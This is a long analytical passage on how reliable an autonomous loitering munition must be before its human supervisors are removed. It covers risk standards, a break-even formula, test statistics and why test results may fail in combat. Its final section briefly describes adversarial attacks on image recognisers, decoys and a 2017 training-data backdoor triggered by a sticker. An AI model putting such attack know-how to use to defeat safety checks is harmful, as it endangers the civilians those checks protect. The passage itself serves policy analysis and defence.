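In Stars and Stripes' *Army stands behind Patriot missile system as critics question its value*, an officer named Green, who had led a Patriot task force in Israel during the war, defended the system's record by counting flights. More than 15,800 had taken place over Iraq by mid-April, so he put the success rate "in the realm of 99.8 percent" even if Patriots were to blame for both shootdowns. Two errors in 15,800 flights is actually a success rate of nearly 99.99%. But Hawley, the Army psychologist who reviewed the system's operators, counted only 11 US Patriot engagements, and two wrong engagements out of 11 is an error rate of 18%. Green's figure is relevant to a pilot about to fly past a battery,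 but the 18% is more relevant to a crew deciding whether to trust the computer when it calls for a launch. Eleven engagements are too few to give a precise rate, however. Neither figure includes a third mistake, reported in Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, in which a Patriot tracked a US fighter and the fighter bombed a radar in response.

A threshold for lifting supervision should probably limit the share of engagements that are wrong, because supervisors check engagements. A limit on wrong engagements per hour would be easy to meet by flying over empty ground. But a limit per engagement means little unless the rule also specifies how scarce targets may be. For example, the rule could allow unsupervised use only where at least one vehicle in ten is likely to be a target, if intelligence can support such an estimate.

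Engineers could instead make the software more cautious. If it detected 90% of targets and falsely flagged only 0.02% of other vehicles, wrong engagements near the town would fall to about 2%, but the software would miss nearly one in ten of the tanks it would otherwise have detected.

### Which operating conditions

The munition should also have to meet the limit separately in each set of conditions. Suppose the limit is 8 wrong engagements in 10,000. If 95% of engagements take place in open desert, with 4 wrong in 10,000, and 5% take place in towns, with 80 wrong in 10,000, the average is 7.8 in 10,000. The munition would pass on the average even though its error rate in towns is ten times the limit.

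The conditions have to include the information available to the weapon. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) argues that combatants need a reliable way of telling civilians from fighters, and that a correct identification is not enough if it was lucky. Its example is a drone that normally identifies targets using its own software, a human operator and separate surveillance. If the drone loses communications and has only its camera, it may no longer have sufficient grounds to attack and may have to withdraw, even if its next identification would have been right. If the invented munition's rate was measured with a live map of friendly vehicles, that rate should not count towards permission to attack without such a map.

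### Fixed limits from weapons safety and aviation

The simplest standard is an absolute rate, and the Pentagon already has a scale of them. The Department of Defense uses *System Safety* (2012), or MIL-STD-882E, as its general method for assessing hazards in equipment. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a guide to defence purchasing, lists AI and autonomous weapons among the things the standard covers. Assessors rate how bad an accident could be and how likely it is, then look up the risk on a grid. One death is enough for the worst severity level, "catastrophic". The lowest probability level for a hazard that still exists, "improbable", generally means less than one in a million.

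If a wrong engagement by the munition kills someone, a rate of 20 wrong engagements in 1,000 is a "high" risk. A rate between one in a thousand and one in a million, which the standard's users call "remote", is a "serious" risk. Below one in a million the risk is "medium", and it can never be "low" while the hazard exists. These ratings help determine which official must accept the risk, but none of them prohibits the weapon. For "serious" and "high" risks, a representative of the weapon's users must also agree.

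The origin of the one-in-a-million figure is less scientific than its place in a military standard suggests. According to slides on the standard's history in the archive of NDIA, a US defence industry association, the numbers came from a committee, and one in a million came from the munitions world, where it seemed "unapproachable". The committee had too few probability levels to make each one ten times lower than the last, so it jumped from one in a thousand to one in a million. A munition that errs 8 times in 10,000 therefore gets the same rating as one that errs twice in a million.

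According to the slides, the numbers in the previous edition apply to a single item rather than a fleet. If a force launches 100,000 munitions and each has an 8 in 10,000 chance of a wrong engagement, the force should expect about 80 wrong engagements.

Software fits this scale badly because, as the standard warns, the probability of a software failure "cannot be based on historical data". The standard instead classifies software by how much control it has and whether anything can intervene in time. This classification determines how thoroughly engineers must analyse and test it. Software that could kill someone requires the most demanding level of analysis and testing even when an independent safety mechanism has time to intervene, so the possibility of a last-second abort does not lower the requirement. Software that needs someone else to complete its command can qualify for a slightly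 lower level if it also has independent backups, which seems to favour prior approval.

Aviation's limit is far stricter. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US aviation regulator's guidance on airliner design, sets the acceptable probability of a catastrophic failure at about one in a billion per flight hour. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the overall goal is less than one accident caused by aircraft systems in 10 million hours. The one-in-a-billion limit comes from dividing that goal among an assumed 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident on a large aircraft.

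If the hypothetical munition makes one engagement per flight hour, its rate of 20 wrong engagements in 1,000 is 20 million times the aviation limit. The comparison is unfair to the munition because, unlike an airliner, it is built to find and attack targets. It is also too lenient, because the FAA's probabilities cover bird strikes and lightning but not sabotage or similar deliberate acts, and an enemy will work hard to make the munition fail.

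The FAA requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. This rule, which sets no numerical threshold, may be aviation's more useful lesson. An unsupervised munition that relies on one camera and one recognition program breaks the rule, because one misidentification can kill a busload of people. A designer could comply by adding a second check that fails for different reasons, such as a person or a different kind of sensor.

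*The New Iron Triangle*, a paper from the US advocacy group ARI, proposes that Congress require reliability certification for military AI, modeled on the FAA's. It argues that a fast, sophisticated targeting system with many false positives "isn't capable", so reliability is part of performance rather than a competing goal. This is a good argument for certification, but it doesn't establish how reliable a system must be to pass. The FAA uses its numerical thresholds to supplement engineering judgment, and meeting them provides only some of the evidence a design needs.

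### Parity with human soldiers

A more intuitive standard would let the munition work alone once it errs no more often than a person doing the same job, but nobody knows how often people err. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in action, or 24%. That share was high partly because Iraqi forces killed so few. It can't be converted into an error rate per engagement, because nobody counted how often US troops fired or correctly held their fire.

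Records of civilian deaths are worse. For *The Uncounted*, a 2017 New York Times Magazine investigation, Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 airstrikes in northern Iraq. They found that about one in five of the US-led coalition's strikes had killed civilians, while the coalition's own figures implied about one in 157. The sites were not a random sample, so the true rate could be far from one in five. A strike that kills civilians is also not always a wrong engagement, because the law permits some incidental harm. Still, if the official figure could be wrong by a factor of 30, it cannot be used as the reliability threshold.

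A ministry could collect better data by showing the same recorded scenes to drone crews and to the munition's software. It would have to choose which crews to test, since a tired conscript sets a lower standard than a rested specialist.

Even with good data, parity with a human pilot may be the wrong goal. Suppose the pilot and the munition each make 15 wrong engagements in 1,000 when working alone, and a supervisor stops half of the munition's. The munition has reached parity, but removing its supervisor would still double wrong engagements from 7.5 to 15 per 1,000.

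### Beating the supervised weapon

That example suggests comparing the unsupervised munition with a supervised one. The Coons-Reed bill uses this comparison in its exception for weapons "safer and more reliable" than supervised alternatives, though it seems to allow the alternative to be an older and worse weapon.

Comparing the munition with its own supervised version creates the opposite problem. A supervisor who can only abort attacks can prevent wrong engagements but cannot add any, so if the supervisor stops even one, the unsupervised version will have more. This standard in effect makes supervision permanent, unless the comparison also counts the valid attacks that supervisors stop by mistake.

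### Risk as low as practicable

The last kind of standard requires a force to do everything reasonable to reduce the risk. British safety law has worked this way since a 1949 court case about a miner's death. An employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The Department of Defense standard is similar and calls for reducing risk to "the lowest acceptable level within the constraints of cost, schedule, and performance".

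It also ranks the remedies. Designers should first try to eliminate a hazard, then alter the design, then add engineered safeguards, then warnings, and only then rely on procedures and training. If a hazard could kill someone, they should avoid relying on procedures and training alone. An operator with an abort button seems to belong near the bottom of that list. A block on attacks within 500 m of a known school would rank higher, because it works even when the operator is looking elsewhere.

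Under this approach, the operator stays until the burden of keeping one is grossly disproportionate to the harm prevented. The approach adapts well to new technology, since a cheaper radio link makes supervision easier to justify. But commanders have no number to check, and "constraints of schedule" could excuse almost anything during a war.

### The break-even rate

The costs and benefits of supervision can be put into one formula. It needs three inputs besides r, the share of the munition's unsupervised engagements that are wrong:

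- c is the share of valid engagements that supervision wrongly stops;
- d is the share of wrong engagements that it prevents;
- w is how many lost valid engagements one wrong engagement is worth.

For each engagement, supervision prevents dr wrong engagements on average, which is worth drw in valid ones. It costs c(1 − r) valid engagements. Supervision is therefore worth keeping as long as drw is greater than c(1 − r). Setting the two equal and solving for r gives the break-even rate:

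r* = c / (dw + c)

The earlier illustrative figures for the link, the operators' attention and their timing give d = 0.504. If operators try to abort 5% of the valid attacks they can see, they stop about 3.6% of all valid attacks, which rounds to c = 0.04. If one wrong engagement is as bad as losing 100 valid ones, r* is about 0.0008, or 8 in 10,000.

At that rate, about 79 of 100,000 engagements would be wrong. Supervision would prevent about 40 of them and stop about 4,000 valid attacks, or 100 for each wrong engagement prevented. Below that error rate, supervision by the operators would do more harm than good.

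Engineers can estimate c and d from tests, but no test can measure w. Changing it moves the threshold almost in proportion:

| w | Break-even rate | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4% | 1 in 14 |
| 10 | 0.79% | 1 in 130 |
| 100 | 0.079% | 1 in 1,300 |
| 1,000 | 0.0079% | 1 in 13,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.00079% | 1 in 130,000 |

Two officials who agree on every test result could still set thresholds for removing the operator that differ by a factor of a thousand, if one thinks killing a family is as bad as missing ten tanks and the other thinks it is as bad as missing ten thousand. This weighting, w, is a moral and political judgment that elected officials should make openly. Even if they publish only a threshold, anyone who knows c and d can calculate w from it. A limit of 1 in 1,000 implies a w of about 79, and a limit of 1 in a million implies about 79,000. At the munition's current rate of 20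 in 1,000, supervision is worthwhile for anyone who sets w above about 4.

The value of w also depends on the mission. A missed tank may reappear the next day, but if a ship's gun fails to fire at an incoming missile, hundreds of sailors could die. Suppose a wrong engagement by the ship's gun is therefore only a tenth as bad as a lost valid one. With the same c and d, supervising each shot would be worthwhile only if at least 44% of engagements were wrong. This may be why so many rules are less strict for defensive guns.

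Different controls have different break-even rates. A rule that the munition must abort whenever it loses its link stops the same share of valid and wrong engagements. With w at 100, the rule is worth keeping only while more than about 1% of engagements are wrong. A shutdown command stops very few valid engagements. If it stopped 1 in 10,000 valid engagements and prevented 5% of wrong ones, it would be worth keeping, at the same w, as long as more than about 2 engagements in 100,000 were wrong.

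Under this formula, poor supervision raises the threshold. If operators noticed 40% of errors instead of 70%, d would fall to 0.288 and r* would rise to about 14 in 10,000. A force could therefore qualify to remove its operators by training them badly. To prevent this, the rule should use the c and d of a well-designed override with trained operators. Testers should also measure d when errors are about as rare as the threshold allows.

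Estimating d is ambitious by aviation's standards, because the FAA does not consider it feasible to put probabilities on crew errors. Instead, it assumes that the crew will respond correctly if a warning is recognisable and the response does not overload them. That assumption would be optimistic for an operator with seconds to stop a dive.

The break-even rate applies to engagements, so the software's performance has to be converted to a rate per engagement. If the software detects 99% of targets, a limit of 8 in 10,000 engagements allows it to falsely flag about one in 11,000 harmless vehicles near the front and about one in 125,000 near the town. Showing that a munition meets such a rate takes a great deal of testing. Some people also reject any threshold on principle.

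### What an average hides

The formula treats every wrong engagement as equally bad. A munition that hits eight lone drivers in 10,000 engagements gets the same score as one that hits seven lone drivers and a full bus. The Pentagon's severity scale has the same weakness, because one death and forty deaths both count as "catastrophic". A drafter could count expected deaths instead, or set a separate, much lower limit for attacks that kill many people.

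Errors may also happen together. Thousands of munitions running the same software share its faults, so a bad update could cause 80 wrong engagements in one night rather than over a year. The average would be the same, but commanders would have no chance to notice the pattern after the first few.

A single mistake could also widen a war, for example by killing troops from a country that was not yet fighting. Suppose that one wrong engagement in 1,000 does this, and that each such mistake is as bad as losing a million valid engagements. That raises the average w from 100 to 1,100 and lowers the break-even rate from 8 in 10,000 to about 7 in 100,000. The threshold would then depend almost entirely on two guesses about an event that tests cannot reproduce.

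The average also doesn't show who gets hurt. Suppose tractors make up 2% of the harmless vehicles in an area but half of the munition's false flags. With an overall false-flag rate of 0.2%, a tractor has a 5% chance of attack each time a munition detects it, about 50 times the chance for any other harmless vehicle. Farmers would bear much of the risk but have no say in choosing w, while the soldiers who benefit from more valid attacks belong to the force that sets it.

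The law of war also applies to each attack individually, not to an average across attacks. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that in each attack, attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions. A commander who knows that a school bus will cross the search area at 8 a.m. cannot justify hitting it by citing a certified rate of 8 in 10,000. Meeting the threshold could justify using the munition without an operator in general, but the commander would still have to decide whether to launch it that morning.

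## How much testing it takes to show that a threshold is met

If one wrong engagement is as bad as losing 100 valid ones, the loitering munition can do without its operators once it errs in fewer than about 8 engagements in 10,000. Testers then have to show that its error rate is that low. A hundred engagements without an error would be weak evidence, because the present munition, which errs in 200 in 10,000, has a 13% chance of the same result.

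### Trials without a failure

A trial here is one test engagement, in which the munition picks a target on a range and dives at it with an inert warhead. If it errs in a share p of its engagements, the chance that n trials in a row are all correct is (1 − p)^n. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below p, testers need enough trials that a munition erring at exactly that rate would complete them cleanly only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives:

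n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small rates this is close to 3 divided by p. Each error during the test raises the number of trials:

| Limit on the error rate | Trials with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | About 4,700 | About 6,300 |
| About 8 in 10,000 (the munition) | About 3,800 | About 6,000 | About 7,900 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | About 47,000 | About 63,000 |
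| 1 in a million | About 3 million | About 4.7 million | About 6.3 million |

The 95% confidence level means that a munition at the limit would fail the test at least 95% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the munition is good enough. A rule has to state the confidence level, because the munition would need only about 870 clean trials at 50% confidence but about 5,800 at 99%. The car industry sometimes uses 50% for vehicle components, according to Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report on driverless cars from the research organisation RAND.

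Testers also have to decide in advance how many trials to run and how many errors to allow. Suppose they stop at 3,800 trials if there are no errors, but continue to 6,000 after one error and to 7,900 after two. A munition with an error rate exactly at the limit would then pass about 9% of the time instead of 5%.

A test that allows no errors will reject many good munitions. A munition that errs half as often as the limit allows would pass such a test of 3,800 trials only 22% of the time, and one that errs a tenth as often would pass 74% of the time. Allowing up to two errors in 7,900 trials raises those chances to 39% and 97%, so a manufacturer confident in its product might prefer the longer test.

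Testing also takes many flight hours. If each munition encounters 20 vehicles an hour, as in the earlier illustration, 3,800 engagements take about 1,900 flight hours near the front, where one vehicle in ten is a target, and about 19,000 near a town, where one in a hundred is. Testers could save time by putting more tanks on the range, but then a smaller share of the munition's attacks would be wrong than in real use. If the limit applies separately in five sets of conditions, testers need 19,000 engagements instead of 3,800.

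### Trials that resemble one another

The formula treats each trial as independent, but real trials resemble one another. A hundred engagements in one exercise share the same weather, ground and target vehicles. If the software copes with a muddy tank at noon, it will probably cope with the same tank ten minutes later.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for correlated observations. If each exercise has m runs and the correlation between runs in the same exercise is ρ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always turn out the same), then N runs are worth roughly N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. Suppose the 3,800 runs come from 38 exercises of 100 runs each, with a correlation of 0.05. They are then worth 3,800 / 5.95, or about 640 independent runs. No errors in any of the 3,800 runs would show only that the munition errs less than about once in 210 engagements, a rate nearly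 six times the limit.

Flying more runs in the same exercises barely helps. At that correlation, an exercise gives no more evidence than 20 independent runs, however long it lasts, so 38 exercises give no more than 760 independent runs would. Spreading the runs over more exercises works much better. With ten runs per exercise, about 5,500 runs would match 3,800 independent ones, but testers would have to set up about 550 exercises.

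The correction is only a rough guide when no run fails, because the true value then depends on how errors cluster. A test without failures also provides no data for estimating the correlation. Testers have to estimate it from earlier trials in which the munition made mistakes, so they should keep the records of those trials.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) models a driverless car's safety monitor whose result on one decision could depend on its result on the previous one. When the assessor had some doubt that the decisions were independent, a growing run of successes at first raised the confidence that the assessor could justify, then lowered it towards zero. A very long run of successes can mean either that the software is reliable or that conditions stayed easy. Of the assumptions the paper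 compared, full independence gave the most optimistic answer.

### Why engineers gave up on testing for one in a billion

Two papers from 1993 set out the limits of testing for software on which lives depend. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of about 10 billion hours before failing, so testers would have to run one copy for over a million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years, to expect one failure.

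Butler and Finelli of NASA asked whether testers could find bugs, fix them and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They showed that, with no other evidence, a system that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of running that long again before it fails. A munition that has completed 3,800 engagements without a wrong one therefore has an even chance of completing the next 3,800 without one. By the same reasoning, it has less than a 4% chance of completing 100,000 without a wrong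 one.

Debugging brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In tests of a command and control system, the total running time at the 130th failure was nearly 12 times that at the 40th, but the average time between failures had risen less than fourfold. Testers also can't assume that a repair worked, since it may introduce a new fault. If a munition hits a bus in trial 3,000 and engineers retrain the software, they can't simply count the 2,999 earlier successes toward the new version, because the old version achieved them.

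Neither paper rules out testing at the munition's level of 8 in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini say that statistical methods can support relatively modest reliability goals, and Butler and Finelli's argument concerns failure rates below 1 in 10 million per hour. At one engagement per flight hour, the munition's level takes thousands of times less testing to show than those rates. A force could run the 3,800 varied trials needed if it were willing to pay for them. But a limit of one in a million, the rate labeled "improbable" on the Pentagon's safety scale, would take 3 million trials, more than any force will fly.

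### What driverless cars have shown since

Kalra and Paddock applied the failure-free formula to driverless cars. American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars did no worse, companies would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same 100 cars.

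That second calculation applies to the munition if officials want to estimate its error rate, rather than just show that the rate is below a limit. To estimate it to within 20%, they would need to see about 96 errors, which would take about 120,000 engagements at a rate of 8 errors in 10,000.

Driverless cars have since driven much of that distance. Quartz (2026), citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that Waymo's robotaxis had driven over 220 million miles by March and had 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than human drivers on the same routes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 81% fewer injury crashes per mile over about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo says that its lower rate of injury crashes in Atlanta was statistically significant after just 5.4 million miles.

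These results fit Kalra and Paddock's argument that a few million miles could be enough to assess rates of crashes and injuries, which are much more common than deaths. Even 220 million miles is less than the 275 million death-free miles in their calculation. In a December 2025 exchange quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini defended their RAND conclusion as correct if accident-free driving is the only evidence.

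The munition's testers could also count something more common than wrong engagements, such as the times the software locks on to a harmless vehicle but breaks off before diving. If it did this ten times for every wrong engagement, they would collect data ten times as fast. But they would be relying on that ratio staying the same, and an update that made the software slower to break off would change it.

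The bigger difference is that Waymo drove its miles in service after it had removed the driver, so those miles could not have justified removing the driver. A military that gathered its evidence that way would be testing the unsupervised munition on whoever was in the search area.

### Replay and simulation

Butler and Finelli thought testing could measure extreme reliability only if a system receives inputs rarely in service but testers can feed them in quickly. For a system that gets one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, they estimated that testing would take about 1.3 years.

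The munition's target recogniser partly fits that description. It is a neural network, a program that learned from labelled pictures to pick out armoured vehicles instead of following rules written by engineers. It might make one attack decision per flight hour, but a computer on the ground could test it on thousands of recorded scenes in that time.

Establishing the right answers takes the most time. If a person takes 10 s to check each scene, 3 million scenes take about 8,300 hours, or roughly four working years. The checkers also have to be more accurate than the software. If they mislabel one scene in 1,000, their mistakes will be more common than the errors they are trying to count. Many scenes will come from the same flights, which again raises the problem of similar trials. A munition in flight may also turn for a better look, and a recording does not contain what it would have seen.

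A simulator solves that last problem by drawing a new image whenever the munition moves. It can also stage scenes that are too dangerous or expensive to film, such as a convoy of ambulances under fire. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that testing a complete system may be feasible if testers can automate the tests or trust a realistic simulation.

To check whether a simulator can be trusted, testers fly some of its scenarios for real and compare the results. Suppose the recogniser makes no errors in a million simulated engagements, and then none in 300 matching live ones. The live trials show only that it errs less than about once in 100 engagements. If the simulator leaves out an effect, such as dust on the lens, that causes an error in 1 real engagement in 200, the simulated runs cannot reveal the problem and the 300 live trials have a 22% chance of missing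 it.

A better check of the simulator uses conditions in which the recogniser often fails. If the simulator predicts a 10% error rate in heavy dust, 200 live runs should produce roughly 12 to 28 errors, and a count of 50 would show that the simulator is wrong. Passing such a check in dust, fog and darkness is good evidence that the simulator models those conditions properly, but weaker evidence about rare errors in clear weather, which may have other causes. This problem is worse with learned recognisers, because they can respond to details of texture that a person would not notice and that simulated pictures may get wrong.

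DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, accepts that simulation needs live data, and wrote in its report for the 2024 fiscal year that digital models must go together with live data collection "to validate and update models". *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Jordan and Sparrow, 2025), a presentation from the Institute for Defense Analyses, lists synthetic data and the validation of AI data among the subjects of the Pentagon's newer guidance. Getting live data is also a problem. The advocacy group ARI cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that the department lacks data usable for AI.

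### Counting what testers already believe

Testers usually have some idea how good a weapon is before they test it, and Bayesian methods let them use that knowledge. Before the test, an assessor assigns a probability to each possible error rate. These probabilities are called the "prior", and the assessor then updates them with the test results.

Few people can honestly give a prior, meaning a probability for every possible error rate, yet the result depends heavily on the prior when a test produces almost no failures. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) requires the assessor to state only one belief, such as 90% confidence that a car is 100 times safer than a human driver. The method then considers every prior consistent with that belief and uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

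With that 90% initial confidence, showing that a driverless car is as safe as a human driver takes 69 million death-free miles instead of 275 million. With 10% initial confidence, it takes 476 million. For a target of 1 failure in 1,000 miles, which is close to the munition's level, 90% initial confidence cuts the requirement from about 3,000 miles to fewer than 1,000.

The same formula works for the munition. Suppose the assessor's belief is that it errs less than 8 times in 100,000, a tenth of the limit, and that no recogniser can err less than once in a million. These inputs are illustrative:

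| Initial confidence in the belief | Trials with no errors | Trials with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 7,200 | About 15,000 |
| 50% | About 4,100 | About 12,000 |
| 90% | About 1,050 | About 9,400 |
| 95% | None | About 8,400 |
| No prior (standard formula) | About 3,800 | About 6,000 |

The 95% row shows the danger of relying on an initial belief. An assessor who is already 95% confident that the munition is far better than the limit needs no trials to be 95% confident that it meets the limit. The arithmetic is right, but no test evidence supports the claim, which is only as good as the reasons for the initial belief.

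An error raises the number of trials required much more under this method than under the standard formula. With 90% initial confidence, one wrong engagement raises the requirement ninefold, from about 1,050 trials to about 9,400. A munition as good as the assessor believed should hardly ever err, so an error is also evidence that the initial confidence was too high. A manufacturer should therefore have to commit to one method before testing begins. Otherwise it could claim high initial confidence while the trials go well and switch to the standard formula after the first error.

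The initial belief needs evidence of its own. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded n times out of n. If the assessor knows nothing else, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). To justify 90% confidence this way, a company would need eight earlier recognisers that had all been tested and shown to reach a tenth of the limit. The new recogniser must also resemble the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software.

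Records of past failures also have to be detailed. Salako and Muhammad compared assessors who knew whether each failure was a false alarm or a missed danger with assessors who knew only that a failure had occurred. The extra detail made no difference when there were no failures. After a single failure, the assessor with the vaguer record could regain 95% confidence with far less further testing, in one example about a thousand times less, because that assessor overlooked possibilities that should have been worrying. If the assessor's evidence left open the possibility that one type of failure was practically impossible, then after even one failure of that type, no amount of failure-free operation would restore that confidence. This is another reason to log what kind of target each of the munition's errors involved.

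### Testing the hard cases more often

Testers can also choose scenes in which the munition is likely to fail, run many more of them than would occur by chance, and then scale down the measured failure rate to correct for the oversampling. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

Suppose tractors seen against a low sun account for 1% of engagements, and the munition gets 4% of those wrong. These errors alone amount to 4 wrong engagements in 10,000, half the limit. A random sample of 3,800 trials would include about 38 such scenes and perhaps one or two errors. If testers stage 1,000 such scenes instead, they should see about 40 errors and can estimate the error rate as between about 2.9% and 5.4%.

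Testers still have to cover the other 99% of engagements. On a cautious estimate, the tractors could account for 5.4 of the 8 errors permitted in 10,000, which leaves about 2.5 for everything else. Showing that the munition stays within that limit would take about 12,000 trials without an error. The method is therefore very good at measuring a known weakness but does little to rule out unknown ones.

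The scaling also depends on how common the hard scenes are. If tractors in low sun make up 3% of engagements instead of 1%, they cause 12 wrong engagements in 10,000, and those alone put the munition over its limit. Salako and Muhammad note that such methods typically need validated simulations, detailed failure records or a fully specified prior, so they tend to have the same problems as whichever one they use.

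### Testing parts and proving properties

Testing parts separately appears to require far fewer trials. Suppose the munition attacks only if both its camera and a separate radar sensor identify a tank, and each wrongly approves a target less than once in 50 attempts. About 150 error-free trials of each, or 300 in total, would show that. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong less than once in 2,500 engagements, which is half the limit.

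But sensors tend to fail on the same difficult targets. If the radar is wrong in half the cases where the camera is wrong, the pair could err once in 100 engagements. Littlewood and Strigini report that in experiments with separately written programs, using several versions improved reliability, but by much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. To learn how often both sensors fail together, testers have to test them together, which again requires the 3,800 trials.

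Component tests are more useful for simple parts with one clear job. Testers can switch a munition's disarming circuit on and off thousands of times on a bench. Showing by testing alone that the circuit meets the US rule for rocket termination systems (a reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence) would take 2,995 activations without a failure, which a machine could run in about a day.

For such parts, engineers can also use formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a design always has some property. For example, they could prove that the circuit never arms the warhead after the 30-minute timer expires, whatever the main computer does. The proof covers every possible sequence of inputs, which no number of trials can. But it applies to a description of the circuit, so engineers have to check separately that the factory built what they described.

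A learned recogniser allows only much narrower proofs. Engineers can sometimes prove that small changes in pixel brightness will not change its answer for a particular picture, but they cannot prove that it never mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, because nobody can define a bus in terms of pixels. Zhao and colleagues say that engineers still lack the ability to prove such designs correct, despite intense research. They suggest getting confidence from simpler safety systems that do not use machine learning and can be verified by ordinary means. On the munition, a verified block on attacks near listed schools would limit the damage a bad recogniser can do, but it would not protect a bus on an open road.

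### Putting the evidence together

In practice a force would combine several of these methods, usually in a safety case. The developer states a claim, such as "fewer than 8 wrong engagements in 10,000, by day, in open desert", breaks it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. Jin and Kapusta (2025), from the Defense Department and the research organisation MITRE, propose such a framework for military AI, intended to let the department field AI quickly without overlooking critical risks.

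The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) and *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) cover testing during development. The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, says the second guidebook addresses the "novel challenges of removing human operators". But the office responsible for both guidebooks says on its web page, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, that the methods for assessing such systems are "still emerging" and that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components.

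A safety case can show a reviewer which claims rest on live trials and which rest on a simulator or an engineer's judgment, but it doesn't make weak evidence any stronger. Littlewood and Strigini found that a good development process and a long test without failures together justify more confidence in a product than either alone, though not dramatically more.

Confidence in a claim also falls as the claim relies on more assumptions. Suppose the claim about the munition holds only if the simulator is realistic, the range resembles the battlefield, the labels are right and the trials were varied enough. If a reviewer is 95% sure of each, and the doubts are independent, the reviewer can be only about 81% sure that all four hold. A rule that requires 95% confidence should therefore specify whether it means the statistical result alone or the whole argument, because a munition could meet the first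 standard and fall well short of the second.

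## Why test results may not hold in combat

Suppose the loitering munition completes 3,800 varied trials without a wrong engagement. That result is valid only for the software version, targets and places tested. In a war the enemy will disguise the targets, commanders may send the munition somewhere new, and engineers will keep revising the software.

### When the enemy adapts

Testers try to sample conditions in the proportions in which they occur, but an enemy can make the difficult ones more common. In the earlier illustration, tractors seen against a low sun made up 1% of engagements, and the munition got 4% of those wrong. If the enemy notices this and moves its vehicles past working farms at dusk until such scenes make up 30% of engagements, those scenes alone will cause 120 wrong engagements in 10,000. That is 15 times the limit of 8, even though the software's error rate for each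 kind of scene is the same as it was in testing.

Finding a weakness in an AI system may take no technical skill. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military AI, has described an experiment by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Engineers spent several days training a detector on Marines walking around, then asked eight Marines to reach it undetected. The detector missed all eight, including two who somersaulted for 300 metres, two who hid under a cardboard box and one who dressed up as a fir tree.

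Decoys cause wrong engagements, whereas the Marines caused missed targets. In 2022 Ukraine's wooden copies of rocket launchers reportedly drew at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Suppose an enemy adds 50 decoy tanks to the 1,000 vehicles near the front, and the munitions attack 45 of them. The share of wrong engagements rises from about 2% to about 32%. Hitting a decoy in an empty field only wastes a munition, but the enemy can also park one beside a farmhouse, where a strike could kill civilians. Adding a second sensor that detects heat gives limited protection, because a heater inside the decoy can imitate a warm engine.

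Other tricks fool only the software. A neural network gives each possible label a score, and anyone with a copy of the network can calculate which small changes to a picture would shift the scores most. ARI cites demonstrations in which pieces of tape made software read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. In a 2018 experiment, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues got this result in every laboratory picture and in about 85% of the video frames they filmed from a moving car. Later researchers made cars harder for a detector to find from above by placing printed patterns on and around them. An enemy that recovers an unexploded munition may get a copy of its network, as Ukrainian investigators did when they read the unencrypted computer of a Russian drone.

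An enemy might also tamper with the training pictures, which ARI calls one of the two most worrying attacks. In 2017, researchers at New York University trained a network to misread stop signs that had a small sticker on them. It read ordinary signs normally, so a test without the sticker would not have revealed the problem.

ARI argues that people should stay in or on the loop because they can recognise such attacks. This argument is convincing for a stop sign with tape on it, provided the operator looks at the picture and not only at the software's label, but less convincing for a decoy built to fool people.

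### When the setting changes

A recogniser can also fail without enemy action. It learns whatever separated tanks from other objects in its training pictures, which may include the colour of the ground or the angle of the camera.

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program that had done well at finding a single missile viewed at an oblique angle. When the Air Force tried it on several missiles seen from nearly overhead, it was right only about 25% of the time, according to the trade outlet Defense One. Its confidence score was about 90%, so an operator who relied on that score would have had no warning of the errors.

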